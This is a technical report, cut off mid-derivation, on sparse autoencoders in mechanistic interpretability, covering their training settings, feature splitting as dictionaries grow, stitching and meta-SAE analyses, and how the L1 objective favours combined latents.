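# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and whether the concepts they find depend on the instrument

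## Sparse autoencoders and the settings their users choose

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can inspect and name. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network arrives at its outputs. For a language model, it produces thousands or even millions of units, many of which become active on something recognisable, such as French text or a mention of a dog. Which units it produces depends on both the language model and the settings the researcher chooses beforehand, such as how many units there will be and how many can be active at once. When there are more units, several narrower ones often replace a broad one, an effect researchers call feature splitting.

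### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called its activation vector. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the main activation vector is the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Most layers also contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which expands the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately, and compresses the result. The entries of the expanded vector are called neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that applying the function to each entry separately makes each neuron a meaningful axis. Nothing singles out particular axes of the residual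 stream in this way.

Reading a network neuron by neuron is difficult because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they can infer little about what the model is processing from knowing that the neuron is active.

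If neurons are the wrong unit, directions may be a better one. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any neuron. An activation vector $x$ is then roughly a weighted sum,

$$x \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i ,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. Two ideas sit inside this formula: concepts combine by addition, and a stronger or more certain concept has a longer vector. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which all concepts are best represented this way, from a weak version that covers only some. The weak one has a good deal of support, because simple linear classifiers can read many concepts off activations and adding a direction often changes a model's behaviour as expected.

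The strong version looks doubtful. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also constructed two directions that each steer towards one task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so a network may never produce them in ordinary use, but Hewitt replies that nobody has shown vectors from sparse autoencoders to be any more natural. Some directions could still behave linearly, which is all the weak version requires.

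A second hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, along directions that overlap. This is possible because a space with $n$ dimensions has room for many more than $n$ nearly perpendicular directions, although only $n$ can be exactly perpendicular to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. Superposition appeared when the features were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs, and it caused interference between overlapping directions.

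*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three features are represented by directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength $t$, a readout along its direction gives $t$ and readouts along the other two give $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the unwanted values, so two dimensions hold three features without error. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. If all three are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no features.

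Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since many feature directions would have a component along each neuron's axis, but there are other explanations. Shi and colleagues note that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on–off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training favours the mixed neuron.

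In 2026 several researchers questioned whether neurons mix concepts as much as the field had assumed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in one open model have one main function. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons provide as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders do.

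These figures rest partly on a judgement about what counts as one job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also found that one model's loss rose by only 2.9% when they switched off the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, leaving many to interpret. The dispute also mostly concerns MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition in the residual stream. The residual stream's axes have no special meaning, so it can't be interpreted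 neuron by neuron, and the case for a learned list of directions is probably strongest there.

### From an activation vector to a list of latents

To train a sparse autoencoder, a researcher picks one place in the network, runs a large body of text through it and records the activation vectors. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of them, all from a single layer of 512 neurons. The network itself stays frozen throughout. Each recorded vector $x$, with $n$ entries, then goes through two steps. The encoder computes

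$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e),$$

where $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights with $K$ rows and $b_e$ is a list of $K$ learned offsets. The result $z$ has $K$ entries, none of them negative. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one latent, and $K$, usually several times larger than $n$, is the dictionary size. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the latents,

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i d_i ,$$

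where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that this latent contributes when active, and $b_d$ is one more learned offset. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make the following loss small, on average over the recorded vectors:

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations, weighted by $\lambda$. Researchers want to minimize the number of active latents, known as L0, but this number doesn't change when an activation changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. They penalize the sum instead. They also fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction.

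The three directions in a plane, $d_1=(1,\,0)$, $d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and $d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$, are enough to build a small sparse autoencoder. The encoder and decoder both use these directions, all offsets are zero and $\lambda=0.1$. For the input $x=(2,\,0.2)$, the encoder's products are $2$, about $-0.83$ and about $-1.17$. The ReLU replaces the negative products with zero, which gives $z=(2,0,0)$. The decoder returns $\hat{x}=(2,\,0)$. The squared error is $0.04$ and the penalty is $0.2$, so the loss is $0.24$.

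The code $z=(3,1,1)$ would give exactly the same reconstruction, since the three directions sum to zero. The two codes have the same error term and differ only in the penalty, which is $0.5$ for this code and $0.2$ for the original. So with more latents than dimensions, the data do not determine a unique description of a vector, and the choice depends on the preference for few active latents. The penalty also lowers activations, an effect researchers call shrinkage. If the first latent's activation were $1.95$ instead of $2$, the loss would drop slightly, to $0.2375$, even though the reconstruction would be worse.

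Before language models existed, neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers looked for sparse descriptions of images and sounds, an approach called dictionary learning. They typically ran a new search for the best description of each input. A sparse autoencoder predicts the description in one pass, which makes it practical to process billions of inputs. Bricken and colleagues preferred it partly because they worried that the older search methods might be "too strong" and recover structure that the model itself cannot access.

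### What the user sets

Somebody has to make six choices before training starts.

| Setting | What the researcher chooses | What turning it does |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size (width) | The number of latents, $K$ | More latents allow a closer reconstruction and tend to be more specific |
| Sparsity level (L0) | How many latents are active on an average input | Fewer active latents give a shorter description of each input and a larger error |
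| Architecture | The rule that decides which latents stay active | A different rule spreads the active latents differently over inputs and may remove shrinkage |
| Layer and site | Which vector in the network to record | A different site changes the object of study, for example from the running total to one block's contribution |
| Training data | The text that produces the activations | Different text changes which patterns are common enough to earn a latent |
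| Seed | The number that fixes the random starting point | A new seed can return different latents with everything else unchanged |

The architecture row covers several designs. In the original L1 design, the user sets $\lambda$ and measures the resulting L0 afterwards. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the user chooses the sparsity directly. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each latent and leaves activations above it unchanged. Barez and colleagues report common values of $k$ between 32 and 150, and dictionaries from 2 to 16 times as large as the vector they reconstruct, with the larger ones in later layers. Bricken and colleagues tried a much wider range of dictionary sizes on their one small layer, from 512 to 131,072 latents.

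Published latents come with a record of these choices. One page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, lists a dictionary of 24,576 latents, a standard ReLU architecture, the residual stream entering layer 8 and a training set called OpenWebText. The intended use can also guide the choices. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* reports that the company tried various datasets and chose a collection of chat conversations because it gave the most effective latents for chat applications.

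No score shows which settings are right. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time looking for a number that would tell them whether an autoencoder was working, and found nothing satisfactory. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, observes that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which is separate from recovering a particular structure in the network. A low loss therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found that structure. Researchers can check this in a synthetic test, where they planted the structure themselves, but in a language model they have no known structure to compare against.

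### Latents, features and names

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for what the network represents and for what the autoencoder learned, which makes it hard to ask whether the two agree. This report uses "feature" for a property that the network itself represents or uses, and "latent" for one learned unit of a sparse autoencoder, with an activation and a decoder direction.

The researcher chooses the number of latents, but the number of features is not known exactly, and a given latent may not match any of them. Barez and colleagues report that between a tenth and a half of the latents in a poorly tuned autoencoder almost never fire. Several latents may share one feature. A latent for a general property may also fail to fire on some instances of that property because a more specific latent fires instead, a failure known as feature absorption.

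A latent initially has only an index number, so researchers have to work out what to call it. They usually start by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what those passages have in common. For large dictionaries, a language model reads the passages and writes a short description. Researchers can then score the description by how well it predicts the latent's activation on new text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used this kind of automated scoring to argue that latents are easier to interpret than the units that comparable methods produce. Researchers can also raise a latent's activation, or set it to zero, and observe how the model's output changes.

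A latent's name is weak evidence of what it responds to if it is based only on top examples, since a latent that fires most strongly on labradors may also fire, less strongly, on all other dogs. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for a description that also holds up on unseen text, including near misses chosen to make it fail. Even a description that passes shows only when the latent fires, not what effect the firing has. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, class this as evidence of association, which cannot by itself support a claim about cause. What makes a unit fire can differ greatly from its effect on the output. For example, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" to a model's output on two unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of what makes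 this neuron fire doesn't mention the name.

Interventions test more directly whether a model uses a latent, but they can also mislead. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction discards the reconstruction error, so careful experimenters add the error back and change only the latent being tested. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and others. A direction can combine one component that tracks a concept but has no connection to the output with another that affects the output but is normally dormant. Editing along this direction carries the signal from the first component to the second and changes the model's answer by a route the model was not using. Conversely, if a network carries the same information along two paths, removing a latent it uses may not change the output.

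So a latent can have a convincing name, and even a reliable effect, without being a concept that the network uses. This would matter less if the list of latents were stable. The 2023 paper on interpretable features ends with the hope of "enumerative safety", a complete list of a model's features that would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception. That hope assumes there is a single list to complete. Bricken and colleagues were more guarded. They asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and took no side, although finding similar features in different models inclined them towards the first view. Two researchers can study the same layer of the same network and get different lists of latents, all of which people can name, because one chose a larger dictionary or just a different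 seed. It is then unclear what they have found.

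## How features divide as the dictionary grows

Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting in 2023, after training a series of dictionaries on their one-layer language model. They increased the number of latents while keeping the sparsity penalty fixed. The dictionary of 512 latents had one that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and the characters + and /. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

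### From one base64 latent to three

The single latent in the smallest dictionary seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. In the dictionary of 4,096, three latents together cover the same tokens. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit token.

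The remaining latent followed no obvious rule. It responded strongly to the token ICAgICAg, which is six spaces written in base64, so the researchers decoded the strings that activated each latent most. The strings for this latent contained readable text in ASCII, the standard code for English characters, while those for the letter and digit latents contained none. The researchers hadn't set out to look for this difference, and a person would struggle to see it in the undecoded strings. Such a split is hard to explain as an arbitrary cut through a broader latent.

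Other latents divided by subject. One in the smallest dictionary fires on "the" in mathematical prose and makes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely as the next token. The dictionary of 16,384 contains narrower versions, including one that fires in machine-learning text and makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another that fires in abstract algebra and makes "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely. The narrower latents therefore differ both in the text that activates them and in their effects on the model's predictions. Training used only the activations, so the autoencoder had no direct information about those effects.

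To trace a latent from one dictionary to the next, Bricken and colleagues used the cosine similarity between latents' activations, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in exact proportion and 0 for two lists at right angles. Computing it over all the text would understate the link between a broad latent and a narrow one. Suppose a broad latent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a narrow one fires with strength 1 on four of them. Their similarity is $4/\sqrt{100 \times 4} = 0.2$, even though the narrow latent never fires without the broad one. The researchers therefore computed the similarity twice, once on the tokens where the first latent fires and once on the tokens where the second does, and kept the larger value. In this example, the larger value is 1, from the narrow latent's four tokens. They drew a link wherever the larger value exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep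 the diagram small enough to read while still showing much of the splitting.

Bricken and colleagues found that latents could both split and merge between one dictionary size and the next. The links therefore formed a structure "more complex than a tree", since in a tree every narrow latent would descend from one broad latent. A latent for "the" in physics text, for example, could descend from two, because it is related both to a general latent for "the" and to a general latent for physics.

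### True features at different resolutions

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning with unlimited latents would return an idealised set of features, which they called the "true features" (the quotation marks are theirs). On this view, a network stores related features along directions very close together. A small dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, so it covers a whole cluster of features with one less specific latent. Larger dictionaries split the cluster into its members.

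The geometry fits this picture, since latents for the same subject formed tight groups when the researchers plotted the decoder directions of all three dictionaries together. The researchers suggest that features with similar effects on the output need similar neuron activity, and so end up with similar directions. In its summary, Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers worked, called the number of latents a "knob" for varying the resolution. Using more latents shows subtler properties of the model, but the coarse view from a small number is easier to understand.

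If the conjecture is right, choosing the wrong dictionary size does little harm, because a small dictionary is a fair summary of a larger one. The conjecture would also explain some odd results, such as latents that fire on every instance of a single token. It implies that splitting should stop once every true feature has a latent, but Bricken and colleagues did not report that it had, even in their largest dictionary. They allowed that some features may be continuous ranges rather than separate items. In that case, no finite list would describe them uniquely, and finding the correct number of features "may not be well-posed".

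It is also unclear whether the narrow latents correspond to units in the network. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. The network might represent "the" and the subject of the text separately, with the autoencoder combining them because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. Or the network might represent "the" in a physics text as a single unit, which Bricken and colleagues thought was true at least to some extent. A network that added the effect of "the" to the effect of physics would raise the probability of anything that can follow "the" and of physics words in general. A dedicated unit could predict physics nouns more sharply. This would make such a unit useful, although it doesn't establish that the network has one.

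### New concepts and finer versions of old ones

Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones seem to lack altogether. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. A latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. Near these, the two larger dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes, but the researchers found nothing related to earthquakes in the same neighbourhood of the smallest dictionary.

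Whether a concept gets its own latent depends heavily on how often it appears in the training text. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept when the concept's frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the number of latents that ever fire. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion latents that fire. Their largest dictionary had only about 12 million, because nearly two-thirds of its latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. The reconstruction may still contain information about the others, because several broader latents can jointly identify a specific concept. Templeton and colleagues give the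 example of a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York state, which would together identify New York City.

A larger dictionary may add concepts, subdivide old ones, or do both. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). The "true features" would have to meet this standard to serve as the basic parts of a network.

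The first method, called stitching, adds latents from a large dictionary to a small one and measures the change in reconstruction error. Suppose an activation vector contains 2 units of some direction. If the small dictionary contributes nothing along that direction, adding a latent that contributes 2 units lowers the squared error from 4 to 0. If the small dictionary already contributes those 2 units, adding the latent brings the total to 4 and raises the squared error from 0 to 4. A fall in error therefore suggests that the latent adds new information, and a rise suggests that it duplicates information already in the small dictionary.

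Leask and colleagues applied this to eight dictionaries, from 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too much computation, so they compared decoder directions as a shortcut. They called a latent from the larger dictionary "novel" if its direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every direction in the smaller one, and a "reconstruction" latent otherwise. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024), an earlier account of the work, gives the counts for adding each of 1,536 latents, one at a time, to the dictionary of 768.

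| Highest similarity to a latent in the small dictionary | Latents that lowered the error | Latents that raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents at once cut the error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the small dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent is active, the small dictionary's error rises by 0.589 above its usual level, about twice the rise for the larger dictionary. The small dictionary therefore seems to be missing something about this phrase. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the cut-off, so most of the novelty seems to come from the difference in size.

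Part of the 10% gain may come from using more latents per input, since the average number active rose from about 35 to 53 in the stitched dictionary. Bussmann and Leask note that relaxing the sparsity penalty would also lower the error. The improvement on "make sure" is better evidence of missing information, because it occurs on the inputs where the latent should matter.

Leask and colleagues grouped each reconstruction latent with the latents it resembled in the small dictionary, then swapped each group as a whole, replacing the old latents with the new ones. Most swaps increased the error, but nearly all reduced the number of active latents, so the larger dictionary represented much the same information with fewer latents active at a time. By adding the novel latents and then making these swaps, they could move in small steps from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288.

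It is less clear that there are two distinct kinds of latent. Similarity is continuous, and Bussmann and Leask say that they chose the cut-off "somewhat arbitrarily", although it is near the similarity above which most latents raise the error instead of lowering it. In two dictionaries for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, that threshold was closer to 0.4. Almost a third of the GPT-2 latents above the cut-off lowered the error, so they seem to add some information while largely restating an older latent.

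Decoder directions also give no information about when latents fire. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that similarity of direction and similarity of activation can vary independently, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. For example, a latent might split into two that keep its direction but divide its inputs between them, so that they never fire together. Suvorikova and colleagues also define a causal similarity, which compares how removing each latent's contribution changes the model's output. Latents with perpendicular directions can have the same effect on the output, so a latent with a new direction may still be causally redundant.

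These disagreements are possible, but the measures may agree better in trained dictionaries. Between the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, Leask and colleagues found that decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity, counting only pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5. This supports the matches between latents with similar decoder directions. It is less help with latents such as the one for "make sure", whose best match has a decoder similarity well below 0.5.

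### Taking the Einstein latent apart

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, much as Bricken and colleagues had found when their links did not form a tree. Leask and colleagues suspected that the larger dictionary was combining features. They illustrated this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two to describe a blue square, while a larger one with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary's latents, although "blue square" is not a new feature.

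To look for combinations like this, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, and called it a meta-SAE. It received no activations from the language model. Its data were the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary, and it had to rebuild each direction $d_j$ as

$$d_j \approx c + \sum_m a_{jm} u_m ,$$

where $c$ is a learned offset, $u_m$ is the direction of meta-latent $m$, and $a_{jm}$ is the amount of it in latent $j$. There were 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each direction.

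The best-known example is a latent that fires on mentions of Albert Einstein. Its direction is roughly a sum of meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. When the Einstein latent fires, it adds roughly what these six would add if they were all active in fixed proportions. The proportions never change because a latent has only one direction. A slightly stranger example is a latent for the Android operating system, which breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

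Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions by giving a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it which of five latents they belonged to. The model chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were latents picked at random. Descriptions that mention scientists and Germany could identify Einstein among unrelated subjects even if they described the latent poorly.

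The decompositions are also far from complete, since the meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the directions. As a rough illustration, if four perpendicular parts of equal size account for 55% of the squared length of a direction of length 1, each part has a length of about 0.37 and the remainder is longer, at about 0.67. The remainder could be something specific to Einstein, or more parts that the meta-SAE failed to find.

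Even a perfect decomposition could be read in two ways. Leask and colleagues found that the meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from ordinary dictionaries and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. They take this to mean that the latents of large dictionaries are compositions of latents from smaller ones. But if the conjecture about true features is right, related directions should also lie close together. A latent for digits in base64 would then point mostly the same way as the general base64 latent, and a meta-SAE would find that general direction in it, whether or not the digit latent was a feature in its own right. Telling the two readings apart requires intervening on the language model, for example to see whether the supposed parts of the Einstein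 latent have separate effects on the model's output. The paper's tests of meta-latents compare directions and descriptions, without such interventions.

A meta-latent need not be atomic either. It comes from another dictionary whose size the researcher chose, and a different size might give different parts. Leask and colleagues accept that their methods do not identify canonical units, and leave open whether such units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. When they tried to predict labels from a single latent on eight classification datasets, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied by dataset.

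Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, used the same idea to change the latents, training a meta-SAE alongside the main autoencoder and penalising the main autoencoder whenever its directions were easy to rebuild from meta-latents. On GPT-2 Large, this reduced the average overlap between latents (measured by the coefficient $|\phi|$) by 7.5%. Replacing activations with their reconstructions raised the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an autoencoder trained without the penalty. How far a latent can be decomposed therefore depends partly on the training objective, though the improvement so far is small.

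### Latents that persist and parents that return

Later work is more favourable to the conjecture about true features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a network builds each vector from a few features in a fixed list. They prove that, under certain conditions, this list is the only efficient one. Any shorter list that still describes every vector exactly must use at least twice as many directions as the original on some input. They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the features should still approximately recover the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones.

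To test this, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, networks that turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features recovered by a dictionary of roughly 4,000 latents had matches at all five larger sizes. That is much more stability than one would expect if each larger dictionary simply split the features of the previous one. It is also compatible with the stitching results, since a larger dictionary can keep an old latent while adding both new concepts and combinations.

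The theory also predicts that parent features, the general ones that split, can return as the dictionary grows. If a parent is a true feature, narrower latents may replace it at intermediate sizes, but it should reappear once the dictionary is large enough to hold both the parent and its children. Peng and colleagues call this "mesoscale" splitting, and looked for it in hierarchies of prefixes, places and biological species. In all three, recovery at every level was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries, and in some cases recovery of the parents fell before rising again. In those cases, a researcher who stopped at an intermediate size would have seen only the fall, and could easily have concluded that larger dictionaries always replace general latents with specific ones.

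The uniqueness proof does not cover the blue square, because it requires every possible set of features, up to the number that can be active at once, to occur together at freely varying strengths. Nothing is both red and blue, so this condition fails and the list of nine combinations remains a possible alternative. Language also has many features that exclude one another, as letters and digits do in the base64 case. Peng and colleagues have a separate proof for hierarchies, where a child feature never occurs without its parent. It still predicts that large enough dictionaries will recover both parent and child.

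Their evidence comes from embedding models and may not carry over to the internal layers of models that generate text. The prediction also depends on allowing a suitable number of latents to be active. In the proofs, this number equals the largest number of true features that can combine in one vector. Simulations by Peng and colleagues show some leeway, but nobody knows the number for a real network.

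## Why the training objective rewards splitting

A larger dictionary can split a latent even when the network has no finer features to find, because the training loss penalizes activation as well as reconstruction error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) traces this explanation to Demian Till, who argued in 2024 that an autoencoder with enough latents should encode combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

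### What a combined latent saves

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, each of length 1, and an input contains both at strength 1. A dictionary with one latent per feature reconstructs this input with two activations of 1, which add up to 2 in the L1 penalty. If the dictionary also has a latent for the pair, its direction must have length 1 too, so it is $(\phi_1+\phi_2)/\sqrt{2}$. This latent alone can reconstruct the input, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is almost 30% lower.

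This only works if the two single-feature latents are inactive when the pair latent fires, which an ordinary ReLU encoder can ensure. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of the two features. If the encoder applies the ReLU to $x_1-x_2$ for the first latent, $x_2-x_1$ for the second and $\sqrt{2}\,(x_1+x_2-1)$ for the pair, then exactly one latent fires on each of the inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The first latent now means "the first feature without the second", although its decoder direction is still $\phi_1$.

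The features need not be perpendicular or related in meaning. The length of a sum of vectors is never greater than the sum of their lengths, so the exact code with the lowest L1 penalty for any vector is a single latent pointing in its direction. A wide dictionary can therefore keep lowering the penalty by adding latents for particular combinations of features. For example, if two perpendicular features have strengths 2 and 1, coding them separately gives a penalty of 3. Using the pair latent for the shared part and the first latent for the rest reduces it to about 2.41, and a new latent for exactly this proportion reduces it to $\sqrt{5}\approx 2.24$.

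A combined latent takes up a place in the dictionary that another latent could use. With a penalty weight of $\lambda=0.1$, the pair latent lowers the loss by about 0.06 each time the pair occurs. If the dictionary lacks a third feature, also of strength 1, a latent for it would remove an error of 1 and add a penalty of 0.1, lowering the loss by 0.9 each time that feature occurs. Ignoring shrinkage, the pair latent is therefore the better use of the place only if the pair occurs more than about 15 times as often as the third feature. Differences in frequency of that size are common in language. "The" in mathematical prose is far more frequent than the name of any one London borough, so this competition may partly explain why Templeton and colleagues found no latents for many of the boroughs.

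*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### A thousand latents for two features

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested this preference on artificial data with a known number of features. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers. They tossed a coin to choose one of two opposite centres, each at distance 2 from the origin, then added standard normal noise to every coordinate. The two groups overlap so little that one can recover the coin toss from the data point more than 95% of the time.

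The obvious dictionary for these data has two latents, one pointing at each centre. For every penalty weight, Makelov and colleagues searched for the encoder scale and threshold that minimised this dictionary's loss. They compared it with an untrained dictionary of 1,000 latents. They drew its encoder directions at random from a scaled copy of the data distribution, used the same directions with length 1 in the decoder, and gave every latent the same threshold. They tuned only the scale to the penalty weight.

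The random dictionary had a lower total loss than the two-latent dictionary at every penalty weight up to about 7. Above that, the two-latent dictionary fired on fewer than 2% of the data points, so there was little left to compare. Overfitting can't explain the result, because the researchers built the random dictionary without fitting it to a training sample and estimated its loss for unlimited data. When they trained autoencoders with many latents on the same data, the resulting solutions also had many active latents.

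The random latents have the advantage because they point in many directions and can reconstruct some of the noise. The average squared length of a data point is 104, of which the centre contributes 4 and the noise 100. Both ideal latents lie on one line through the origin, and the data have an average squared length of only 5 along that line, so even a perfect two-latent dictionary leaves an error of 99. The random latents do describe the data, but the detail they add is chance variation around two points.

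The result may not apply to language models, because the coin toss accounts for under 4% of the average squared length and a real network's activations presumably contain much more structure than that. The experiment proves that the objective can reward splitting without finer features, but not that it usually does.

Makelov and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". To do this, the model represents whether the name it has to predict came first or second. They trained autoencoders on the activity of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The autoencoders split this two-valued attribute into ten or more latents, each of which fired on a small, mostly separate set of sentences with no clear meaning in common. The latents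 resembled each other across seeds and training sets more than chance would predict, so randomness in training does not fully explain the split. Makelov and colleagues add that the split is not necessarily a failure, because the two-valued attribute may not belong to the best sparse description of the network's activity.

The same head carried the identities of both names, and removing either one changed the model's output. The autoencoders often found a latent for almost every name when it was the one to be predicted. For the repeated name, they never found more than 22 out of 216, even with 8,192 latents available. They were splitting one attribute while largely missing another that the network used. The vectors for the missed names were slightly shorter, and after the vectors for the other names were shrunk, the autoencoders found more of the missed ones. Squared error gives long vectors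 more weight, so a feature's share of the dictionary depends partly on its length as well as its importance to the network.

### Why a parent and its child cannot both stay

Till compares two particular dictionaries. Dorrell asks more generally what must be true of any dictionary that minimises the loss. To answer this, Dorrell leaves out the encoder and lets the activations on each input take whatever nonnegative values give the lowest loss.

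We can make a small change to a finished dictionary and check whether the loss falls. Let A and B be two latents whose decoder directions meet at an angle $\theta$. Suppose that on every input we lower A's activation by a small fraction $\delta$ of B's activation, and that we add the same fraction of A's direction to B's direction. The reconstruction stays the same because B now supplies the missing part. If B's average activation is $m$, A's average activation falls by $\delta m$. The change also lengthens B's direction by about $\delta\cos\theta$, and scaling it back to length 1 raises B's average activation by $\delta m\cos\theta$. The total average activation therefore falls by $\delta m(1-\cos\theta)$.

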